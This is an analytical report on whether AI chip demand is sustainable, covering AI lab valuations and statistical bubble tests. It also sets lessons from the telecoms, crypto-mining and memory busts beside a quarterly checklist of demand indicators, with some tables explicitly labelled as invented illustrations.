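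A company receives the money it raises, but its valuation is calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. Anthropic's valuation rose by $585 billion between February and May, from $380 billion to $965 billion. The second figure includes the $65 billion investment (Fortune, 2026), and the other $520 billion of the increase came from a higher price for existing shares. Newer shares often carry rights that older ones lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails, so the $520 billion probably overstates how much the older shares gained in value.

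Removing the largest rounds shows whether investors are funding AI companies generally or just two of them. The totals below are invented, except for the $217 billion.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | $120 billion | $300 billion | 150% |
| Three largest | $50 billion | $217 billion | 334% |
| All others | $70 billion | $83 billion | 19% |

A comparison of funding totals has to exclude the largest rounds from both periods, but an estimate of how much computing the labs can afford should include them, because OpenAI and Anthropic buy most of the computing.

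Funding statistics record when investors commit money, which may be long before a lab buys any computing with it. Amazon's part of the OpenAI round was $50 billion, but it agreed to pay only $15 billion at the start and made the rest depend on conditions. Labs can also take years to spend what they receive. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

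The total raised in a stock-market listing can exceed the company's own proceeds. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that existing shareholders were selling too and that it would receive nothing from their shares. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, which made the buyers about $14 billion richer on paper but gave Anthropic no extra money for chips.

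### Splitting a share price in two

A share price equals expected earnings per share times the multiple, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of those earnings. If the multiple rises by half and expected earnings stay the same, the share price rises by half.

| | Start | End | Change | Part of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings per share | $4 | $5 | +25% | 55% |
| Multiple | 25 | 30 | +20% | 45% |
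| Share price | $100 | $150 | +50% | 100% |

The two changes multiply (1.25 × 1.20 = 1.50), so the last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Earnings account for ln 1.25 ÷ ln 1.50, or 55 per cent, of the total change.

The multiple can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a company's payments to shareholders grow 5 per cent a year for ever and investors require a return of 9 per cent, the shares are worth 25 times next year's payment (1 ÷ 0.04). If higher interest rates raise the required return to 10 per cent, the shares are worth 20 times that payment, a fifth less, even though sales forecasts have not changed.

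Gains on stakes also affect price-to-earnings multiples based on past earnings. Alphabet's shares cost $324.89 just before its October results. Dividing that price by four times its first-quarter earnings per share gives a multiple of 16, while using third-quarter earnings gives 38, though operating income was nearly the same in both quarters. Expected earnings are a better basis if analysts have left the gains out of their forecasts.

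Dividing an index's multiple of past earnings by its multiple of expected earnings shows how much investors expect earnings to grow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies in the Nasdaq 100 traded at about 34 times past earnings and 25 times expected earnings, which implies that investors expected earnings to rise by about 36 per cent.

The same method works for labs with no profits if revenue is used instead. In February 2026, Anthropic's valuation was about 27 times its run-rate revenue of $14 billion. In May, excluding the new cash, it was 19 times run-rate revenue of $47 billion. The multiple fell by almost a third, so revenue growth accounted for more than all of the $520 billion increase in valuation. This is evidence against treating every large jump in valuation as hype, though 19 times revenue is still a very high price.

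Indices are also flawed measures of AI demand because they contain many companies that sell little AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indices were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares jumped. Adding up the market values of AI companies also counts some value twice, because Amazon's and Alphabet's share prices include their stakes in Anthropic, which now has its own market value.

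### When prices and demand figures parted

| Date | Company | Demand figure | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Oracle | Record backlog of $523 billion, over five times the year before | –11% | Sales below forecasts; higher capex plan |
| January 2026 | Microsoft | Backlog more than doubled in a year, to $625 billion | –10% | Record capex; reliance on OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Alphabet | Cloud backlog nearly doubled in a quarter | +7% after hours | Higher capex plan |
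| July 2026 | Alphabet | Cloud revenue up 82% | –7% | Capex plan raised by $15 billion |
| 30 July 2026 | Microsoft | Azure revenue up 43% | +15.5% | Investment plans unchanged |
| 28 October 2026 | Alphabet | Cloud revenue up 103% | –10% after hours | Revenue and adjusted earnings below forecasts |
| 29 October 2026 | Amazon | Fastest cloud growth in nearly five years | –5% after hours | Capex above forecasts; slow retail growth |

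Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* reports the April reaction, CFO Dive reports those in July, and 凤凰网's *亚马逊2026年Q3财报* (2026) reports Amazon's. After-hours trading is thin, and its prices often change by the next day's close.

Most of these cases were chosen because prices and demand diverged, so they can't show how often that happens, but they do suggest why. Share prices respond to the difference between results and what investors had expected, so doubling cloud revenue won't raise the share price if investors expected more from the company as a whole. Share prices also respond to costs. Google Cloud was growing almost twice as fast as Azure in July, yet Alphabet's shares fell and Microsoft's had what CFO Dive describes as the largest one-day gain in market value in history. Microsoft had also just lowered its capex forecast, though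 only through an accounting change.

A hyperscaler's shares may fall when it raises capex, even though the spending adds to demand for chips. When Alphabet added $15 billion to its capex plan, its investors worried about the return, but the increase meant more business for chipmakers, builders and memory firms.

### Do prices know something that sales figures don't?

Defenders of share prices reply that current figures are the wrong test. Revenue and backlog describe deals customers have already made, while investors try to value profits years ahead and lose money if they guess badly. Some investors also know things that are not yet in any statistics, such as how a new model performs or which customers are about to sign.

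This is a good reason to take prices seriously as forecasts. An investor can work backwards from a price to the sales it requires, then ask whether businesses could plausibly spend that much. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation needed a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, which is four to six times the company's October run-rate.

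But the same share price is consistent with many different futures. PitchBook finds that with a gross margin below 35 per cent, Anthropic's fair value would be 70 to 81 per cent lower. A price war could push the margin that low, and the shares would fall even as customers used more AI than ever. Wang and Chen argue that customers may capture most of the gains from AI, leaving suppliers with little profit. A share price is a forecast of one company's profits, discounted at a rate that varies with interest rates and investors' willingness to take risks, so it is much weaker evidence about how many tokens or chips people will buy.

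Even a correct forecast of chip sales may reveal little about what users want, because a lab's high share price helps it raise money to buy some of the chips.

### Statistical tests for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments can't justify. Wang and Chen propose finding it by combining several methods:

- **Valuation.** Estimate what the shares are worth from future cash flows and subtract the logarithm of that value from the logarithm of the price.
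- **Explosive growth.** Test whether a price tends to rise faster the higher it has already gone.
- **Price patterns.** Look for growth that keeps accelerating, with swings that come closer and closer together.
- **Hype.** Compare news coverage, share issues and fundraising with changes in earnings.
- **Payback.** Check whether AI revenue is high enough for the investment to pay.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", strongest among private labs, thinly profitable software firms and speculative data centres. This is a judgement based on other people's evidence, because they did not run the five methods. They set out hypotheses, data sources and equations for a future study and present no new estimates. Their judgement is sensible, but it would be wrong to cite it as a statistical finding.

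Two other papers from 2026 did run tests, and they seem to disagree. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that the standard test for explosive growth can wrongly detect a bubble when a useful technology raises dividends. They simulated share prices in a world with no speculation, where a new technology raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. The test should give a false alarm in 5 per cent of such cases, but it did so in 93 per cent when applied to prices and 100 per cent when applied to the price-dividend ratio.

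The reason is that investors pay for the extra growth before it arrives. In their model, the technology adds this to the logarithm of the price:

T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the extra dividend growth next year, δ₂ the year after, and so on, and ρ is a discount factor of about 0.97. If AI adds 5 percentage points to growth in each of the next ten years, T is about 0.44 and the price is 55 per cent higher today, before companies have paid any of the extra dividends.

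Chen and colleagues estimated how share prices had historically moved with productivity, investment in information technology and patents. They subtracted the part of the price that these factors explain and tested the rest for explosive growth. They found it from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the dot-com crash. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, they found none in the index, though Tesla and Apple showed some signs of it.

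The second result is less reassuring than it seems, because a bubble can itself raise investment in technology, and subtracting that investment also removes part of the bubble. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their test can't prove speculation is absent. The problem is serious for AI, where labs have paid for some of their computing with money raised at high valuations. Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship between prices and the three measures wasn't stable over time.

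*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) tests the daily share prices of 12 companies for explosive growth, using a method that allows for long periods of unusually large price swings, which can distort the results of the standard test. It finds explosive growth in many of the stocks, and the signs are strongest for Alphabet and TSMC in the current cycle. The test doesn't adjust for the effect of technology, so it is open to the objection that Chen and colleagues raise. The two papers can both be right, because investment and productivity may explain the explosive growth in prices.

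Neither test uses data on chips sold, tokens processed or what customers paid for AI, so neither can measure demand. Sarkar and Wells, for example, find a bubble in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024, but the company's quarterly revenue was $30 billion in the middle of that year and had nearly quadrupled by October 2026.

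## Which indicators turned first in earlier cycles, and how to combine them

Sarkar and Wells found a 2024 bubble in Nvidia's shares, but it was no use as a warning because the company's sales kept rising. Sales did fall after three earlier booms, in telecoms equipment, graphics cards and memory, and the dates show which indicators turned first.

### Telecoms, 1996 to 2002

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a study of bandwidth in the 1990s, traces the claim to UUNET, a network operator with capacity to sell. The claim had once been roughly true, since the study cites growth of about 1,000 per cent a year in 1995 and 1996, which means doubling about every 105 days. Growth then slowed to about 100 per cent a year, the rate given in *Internet growth*, a paper Odlyzko wrote at AT&T's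 research laboratory.

| End of 1997 to end of 2001 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Internet traffic, if it had doubled every 100 days | about 25,000-fold |
| Internet traffic, doubling once a year | 16-fold |
| All traffic on US long-distance networks | about 4-fold |
| Potential capacity of long-distance fibre | about 500-fold |

Total traffic grew only fourfold because the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth in 1997, and telephone calls and private business lines grew much more slowly. Capacity rose 500-fold because companies laid five times as much fibre, and new equipment could send 100 times as much data down each strand. Anyone who believed the 100-day claim would have expected total traffic to rise about 2,500-fold and thought a 500-fold increase in capacity too small.

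Much of the fibre stayed dark, with no equipment connected to it. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported that the price of capacity between major cities had fallen by about 70 per cent in each of the previous three years. At that rate, a carrier whose traffic doubled every year would still lose 40 per cent of its revenue every year (2 × 0.3 = 0.6). The price falls were easy to dismiss at first because many carriers' business plans had assumed double-digit annual declines, according to Lightwave's *Bandwidth price collapse*.

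| Date | Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use | Growth in internet traffic slows to about 100% a year |
| From spring 1999 | Prices | City-to-city capacity falls about 70% a year |
| 27 March 2000 | Share prices | Cisco's market value peaks at $550 billion |
| Second half of 2000 | Financing | "New economy" firms' share of US corporate bond issuance falls from almost 40% to 29% |
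| November 2000 | Company forecast | Cisco raises its sales forecasts |
| December 2000 | Orders | Cisco's orders collapse |
| 18 January 2001 | Company forecast | Nortel predicts 30% growth for the year |
| 6 February 2001 | Results | Cisco reports its first earnings shortfall in over three years |
| April 2001 | Results, financing | Cisco expects sales to fall 30% in a quarter; the carrier Winstar files for bankruptcy |

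By January 2001, Cisco's shares had fallen about 60 per cent from their high. The Irish Times' *Hundred year flood leaves Cisco floundering in deep water* is the source for the peak in Cisco's value. InternetNews' *Market Mayhem Makes Cisco A Bargain* said that January that the next results should allay fears of slower growth. An analyst quoted in CRN's *Networking Stocks Rise And Fall On Chambers' Remarks* said orders had already fallen "off a cliff" in December.

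Companies' own forecasts were the worst guide. CNN Money's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001) reported that Nortel expected sales of $8.1 billion for a quarter that had begun more than two weeks earlier. Actual sales were $6.18 billion, 24 per cent lower, according to Tech Monitor.

Cisco's waiting list was also misleading. Late in 2000 the company was quoting delivery times of 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001), and a former manager told the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001) that some customers had been double- and triple-ordering. Annual sales were no better a guide, because the first half was so strong that Cisco still reported growth of 18 per cent for the year to July 2001.

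In April 2001 Cisco expected to write off about $2.5 billion of excess inventory (Cisco 2001). The charge came to $2.25 billion and covered both parts it owned and parts it had promised to buy. Cisco later reversed $187 million of the charge, mainly because settling its purchase commitments with suppliers cost less than it had expected. A chipmaker with too many supply commitments may therefore lose less than their face value.

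### Loans to telecoms customers

Suppliers' lending was also a warning, though investors could hardly see it. In September 2000 Lucent, another equipment maker, had promised its customers $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees. A year later the total had fallen to $5.3 billion, which hid a rise in the amount customers had drawn, from $2.0 billion to $3.0 billion. Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against losses on that drawn amount.

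Cecilia Ricci, a finance professor, criticised these loans in the summer of 2000, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). Winstar owed Lucent $700 million when it failed the following April. Restricting credit also hurt sales. Lucent's revenue fell 26 per cent in the year to the last quarter of 2000, and its finance chief listed a "more selective" lending programme among the causes, InternetNews reported. Nortel set aside $767 million for customers who might not pay in the third quarter of 2001, slightly more than its $750 million charge for inventory, according to Tech Monitor.

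The loans were hard to add up because suppliers reported them differently. In eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*, Ricci said that 30 per cent of Cisco's revenue depended on vendor financing. According to the same article, Cisco had offered $1.1 billion in financing that year, about 5 per cent of its annual sales. The two figures probably cover different things, and investors had no standard disclosure to check them against.

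### Graphics cards, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 many people bought Nvidia's gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency ether, which meant running calculations to earn new coins. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found in its 2022 order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* that Nvidia had information that mining was a significant factor in its gaming growth but left this out of two quarterly reports. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

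| Date | Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| During 2017 | Prices | Ether rises from under $10 to nearly $800 |
| May–July 2017 | Sales | Nvidia's gaming revenue is up 52% on the year |
| January 2018 | Prices | Ether peaks at about $1,400 |
| 28 February 2018 | Disclosure | Nvidia calls mining a significant factor in gaming growth |
| August 2018 | Orders | Nvidia reports $18 million of sales of mining products, against about $100 million expected |
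| August 2018 | Use | The computing power mining ether peaks |
| Early October 2018 | Share prices | Nvidia's shares peak |
| 15 November 2018 | Company forecast | Nvidia warns of much lower sales |
| Quarter to January 2019 | Sales | Gaming revenue is down 45% on the year |

Nvidia disclosed sales of cards it made specially for miners, but in a separate category from gaming. The SEC concluded that this gave the impression that gaming sales included none to miners. A sales category usually describes a product's intended use, which may differ from how the buyer uses it.

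The price of ether was the best warning, since it determined what miners could earn and anyone could look it up. Suppose gaming sales rise from $100 to $152, and $20 of the $152 comes from miners. If the miners stop buying, sales fall 13 per cent. If they also sell enough used cards to replace $10 of new ones, sales fall 20 per cent, even if gamers want as many cards as before.

Nvidia's share price was little help, because it kept rising for almost nine months after ether peaked. Investors who bought shares between August 2017 and the day of the warning later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2025) let them proceed as a group.

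### Memory, 2020 to 2023

During the pandemic, people bought more computers, factories couldn't keep up, and many customers ordered more chips than they needed.

| Date | Indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Prices | The contract price of a common PC memory chip starts to fall, from $4.10 |
| January 2022 | Share prices | Micron's shares peak |
| January–March 2022 | Use | PC shipments fall below the previous year's |
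| March–May 2022 | Sales | Micron has record revenue of $8.6 billion |
| May 2022 | Orders | Average delivery times for chips peak at about 27 weeks |
| 30 June 2022 | Company forecast | Micron forecasts $7.2 billion for the next quarter |
| December 2022–February 2023 | Sales | Micron's revenue is $3.7 billion, with a $1.4 billion inventory write-down |
| September 2023 | Prices | The memory chip costs $1.30 |

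Prices and PC sales signaled the downturn early, while delivery times and revenue still suggested strong demand. Shortages ended at different times for different chips. Carmakers were still short of some chips when memory makers had too many, so the average delivery time stayed long and did not reveal the coming glut in memory. Financing had little effect because most buyers were established companies paying from their own revenue.

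Nvidia also had a glut in 2022. That August it announced quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion, against a forecast of $8.1 billion, and a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory. Demand for its gaming cards had also fallen quickly four years earlier.

### How much three episodes can prove

The lead times below run to the supplier's first clear public warning.

| Indicator | Cisco, February 2001 | Nvidia, November 2018 | Micron, June 2022 |
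|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | about 21 months | 10 months | about 9 months |
| Use | over 3 years, from slower growth | 3 months | about 3 months |
| Funding | up to 7 months | little role | little role |
| Share prices | 10 months | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| Orders or delivery times | 2 months | 3 months | 1 month |

Prices gave the longest warning in two of the three episodes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If chance alone decided which of five indicators turned first, the same one would come first in at least two of three episodes 52 per cent of the time (1 − 5 × 4 × 3 ÷ 125). The prices also differed in kind, since bandwidth and ether were produced by the equipment, while memory was the equipment itself.

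All three booms also ended in downturns, so they can't show how often prices fall without one. One-year H100 rents fell 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, while sales of AI chips multiplied. Anyone who treated every price fall as a signal would have given up on AI chips before most of the boom. Turning points are also easier to identify afterwards. In spring 2000 nobody could be sure that the fall in Cisco's shares would last.

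The reasons behind the pattern are more persuasive than the number of cycles that show it. Owners with idle capacity have to cut prices to fill it, while equipment they have already ordered keeps arriving, so the price of capacity should fall before equipment sales do. Waiting lists and company forecasts depend on customers' requests, and customers ask for more than they need during a shortage.

Usage is harder to interpret because it may never fall. Internet traffic kept doubling every year throughout the telecoms crash, but Lenain and Paltridge, in *After the Telecommunications Bubble*, found that it had grown less than companies anticipated. Token growth of 100 per cent a year would likewise be bad for chipmakers if their customers had built capacity for 300 per cent.

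### How AI differs

Most of the fibre was unused, whereas customers in late 2026 were paying more to keep three-year-old AI chips. The difference is real but easy to overstate, because Cisco's routers were also scarce a few months before the company wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory. A shortage of new equipment shows that buyers want to install it, but rising rents on old equipment are better evidence that they have work for it.

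The largest AI buyers are richer than the new telecoms carriers were. Microsoft can pay for its capex from its own cash flow, which Winstar never could. But size alone doesn't protect a buyer from failure. WorldCom was one of the largest American carriers, and it went bankrupt in 2002. Neoclouds and AI labs also rely on outside money, as the new carriers did.

AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than fibre, so a glut of them would clear faster than the fibre glut did. Suppose a fifth of all capacity is surplus and use stays level. If owners stop buying, the surplus will be gone in one year if the equipment lasts five years, and in five years if it lasts 25. A chipmaker would still have no sales during the one-year pause.

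### Grading the indicators

The lead times in this table are relative to chip sales, and the grades are judgements based on the three episodes and the evidence in earlier sections.

| Indicator | Closeness to use | Lead time | Sensitivity to price | Dependence on investor funding | Quality of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue from users | High | Several quarters, when growth slows | Medium | Low | Good for Anthropic, poor for most others |
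| Tokens processed | High | Several quarters, when growth slows | Low | Medium, because of free use | Poor |
| Share of chips busy | High | Several quarters | Low | Medium | Very poor |
| Rent on older chips under contract | Medium | Several quarters | It is a price | Medium | Fair |
| Backlog due within a year | Medium | Little | Medium | High if labs signed it | Good |
| Labs' fundraising | Low | Two or more quarters | Low | Total | Fair |
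| Capex on short-lived assets | Low | None | High | Medium | Good |
| Memory and chip-factory sales | Low | One or two quarters | High | Medium | Good |
| Supply commitments | Low | Long in an upturn, none in a downturn | High | Medium | Good |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Low | – | High | Medium | Good |
| Share prices | Low | Weeks to a year, with many false alarms | High | High | Excellent |

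Companies tend to disclose the least about the figures closest to actual use, so ease of access is a poor reason to rely on a figure. AI revenue from users and rental prices for older chips deserve the most weight. User revenue is close to final demand, and rental prices can reveal a surplus while equipment sales are still growing. Nvidia's revenue is accurate and prompt, but other figures will probably turn down before it does.

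### Combining them

1. Put the figures on the same quarter and remove price changes.
2. Group figures that measure the same thing. Chip sales, capex and server exports largely record one purchase at different points, so they count as one piece of evidence.
3. Compare growth in use with growth in installed computing, and check the result against rents.
4. Work out whether customers or investors paid for the growth, using the netting procedure described earlier.
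5. Before the next results, write down which readings would change the conclusion.

The following readings are invented.

| Reading | Change on a year earlier | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | +60% | +33%, because equipment prices rose 20% |
| Installed computing | +80% | +80% |
| AI revenue from users | +50% | +67% in quantity, because prices fell 10% |
| One-year rent on the same chip | –25% | –12%, because new chips do the same work for 15% less |
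| Backlog | +70% | +15% for the part due within a year |
| Labs' computing bill | +50%, from $100 billion to $150 billion | Customers' part +25%; investors' part +88% |

Chip orders are at risk, even though users want much more AI than a year ago and most of the uncorrected figures suggest a boom. Use grew quickly, but computing capacity grew faster, so use per unit of capacity fell by about 7 per cent. Rents fell by more than better chips can explain, which is consistent with capacity outgrowing use. The labs' bill rose by $50 billion from the first year to the second. Customers paid for $60 billion of the bill in the first year and $75 billion in the second, so investors supplied the other $35 billion of the increase.

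One can put a rough number on that risk with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading before a downturn ÷ chance of it otherwise)

Suppose the chance that real chip purchases would fall within a year was 20 per cent before these readings, which is odds of 0.25. Excess falls in rent might be twice as likely before a downturn as at other times, growing reliance on investors 1.5 times as likely, and strong growth in use 0.7 times as likely. The new odds are 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.525, a probability of 34 per cent.

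Rising capex should barely change this estimate, since equipment spending was also rising shortly before earlier downturns. Someone who counted capex, chip sales and exports as three separate reassuring signs, each with a ratio of 0.7, would get 15 per cent and be less worried than before. The ratios are guesses, because three episodes are too few to measure them, and multiplying them assumes that the signs are independent. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes double counting easier to see and people have to state how much weight they give each sign.

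### Common combinations

Rising capex combined with falling rental prices is the pattern closest to telecoms in 1999 and 2000. It can also be harmless, because rents on old chips normally fall as better ones arrive. If rents fall further than better chips would explain, that suggests capacity is growing faster than use, unless customers are still renewing at close to the old price. High capex doesn't rule out weak demand, because companies may have ordered the equipment a year earlier.

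When backlog rises but a smaller share of it converts to revenue, the usual reason is longer contracts, as long as the dollar amount due within a year is still growing. If that amount is shrinking, either data centres are late or customers are postponing their use, and rents can help show which. Rents should hold up or rise if late data centres are making capacity scarce, and fall if customers are leaving capacity free.

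| Combination | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from users up, rents down | Use is growing, but supply is growing faster | Installed computing |
| Tokens up, revenue flat | Cheaper models or more free use | Average price paid per token |
| Supply commitments up, rents down | A chipmaker is betting on demand that users haven't confirmed | Length and price of the supply contracts |
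| Rents up, capex down | Power, parts or credit are limiting construction | Delivery dates and borrowing costs |
| Chip sales up, customers paying later | The seller may be helping weaker buyers | Guarantees and amounts owed |
| Share prices down, rents and revenue up | Higher interest rates, or fears about profits | Whether labs can still raise money |

### A quarterly checklist

Single readings are noisy, so several of the triggers require two quarters in a row. Their exact levels are judgements.

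| Figure | Source | When it appears | What should alter one's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year rent on an older chip | SemiAnalysis; spot prices from Ornn or Silicon Data | Monthly; spot prices daily | Falls of over 10% in two successive quarters, beyond what better chips explain |
| AI revenue from users, after price changes | Anthropic's accounts; other labs' announcements | About six weeks after a quarter, later for the full year | Growth below that of installed computing for two quarters |
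| Investors' part of labs' computing bills | Labs' cash flow and funding rounds | With the accounts; rounds at any time | A rising share for two quarters, or a round that falls well short |
| Capex on short-lived assets | Microsoft; estimates for other hyperscalers | Late January, April, July and October; Oracle about a month before | A fall in real terms while rents are also falling |
| Backlog due within a year | Microsoft; estimates for others | With their results | A fall even though data centres opened on time |
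| TSMC's sales | TSMC | Around the 10th of each month | Three months' sales below the same three a year earlier |
| Memory exports | South Korean government | The 1st of each month, with early figures around the 11th and 21st | Falling value per kilogram, then falling weight |
| Supply commitments, inventory and payment times | Nvidia | Late February, May, August and November | All three rising while rents fall |
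| Investment in computers and data centres | US Bureau of Economic Analysis | About a month after each quarter | A real fall for two quarters |

A single trigger is a reason to look for other explanations, such as a new chip or a delayed building. Two triggers from different groups, such as falling rents and a failed funding round, are a reason to lower a forecast of chip purchases. A forecast of AI use should change only if user figures change too.
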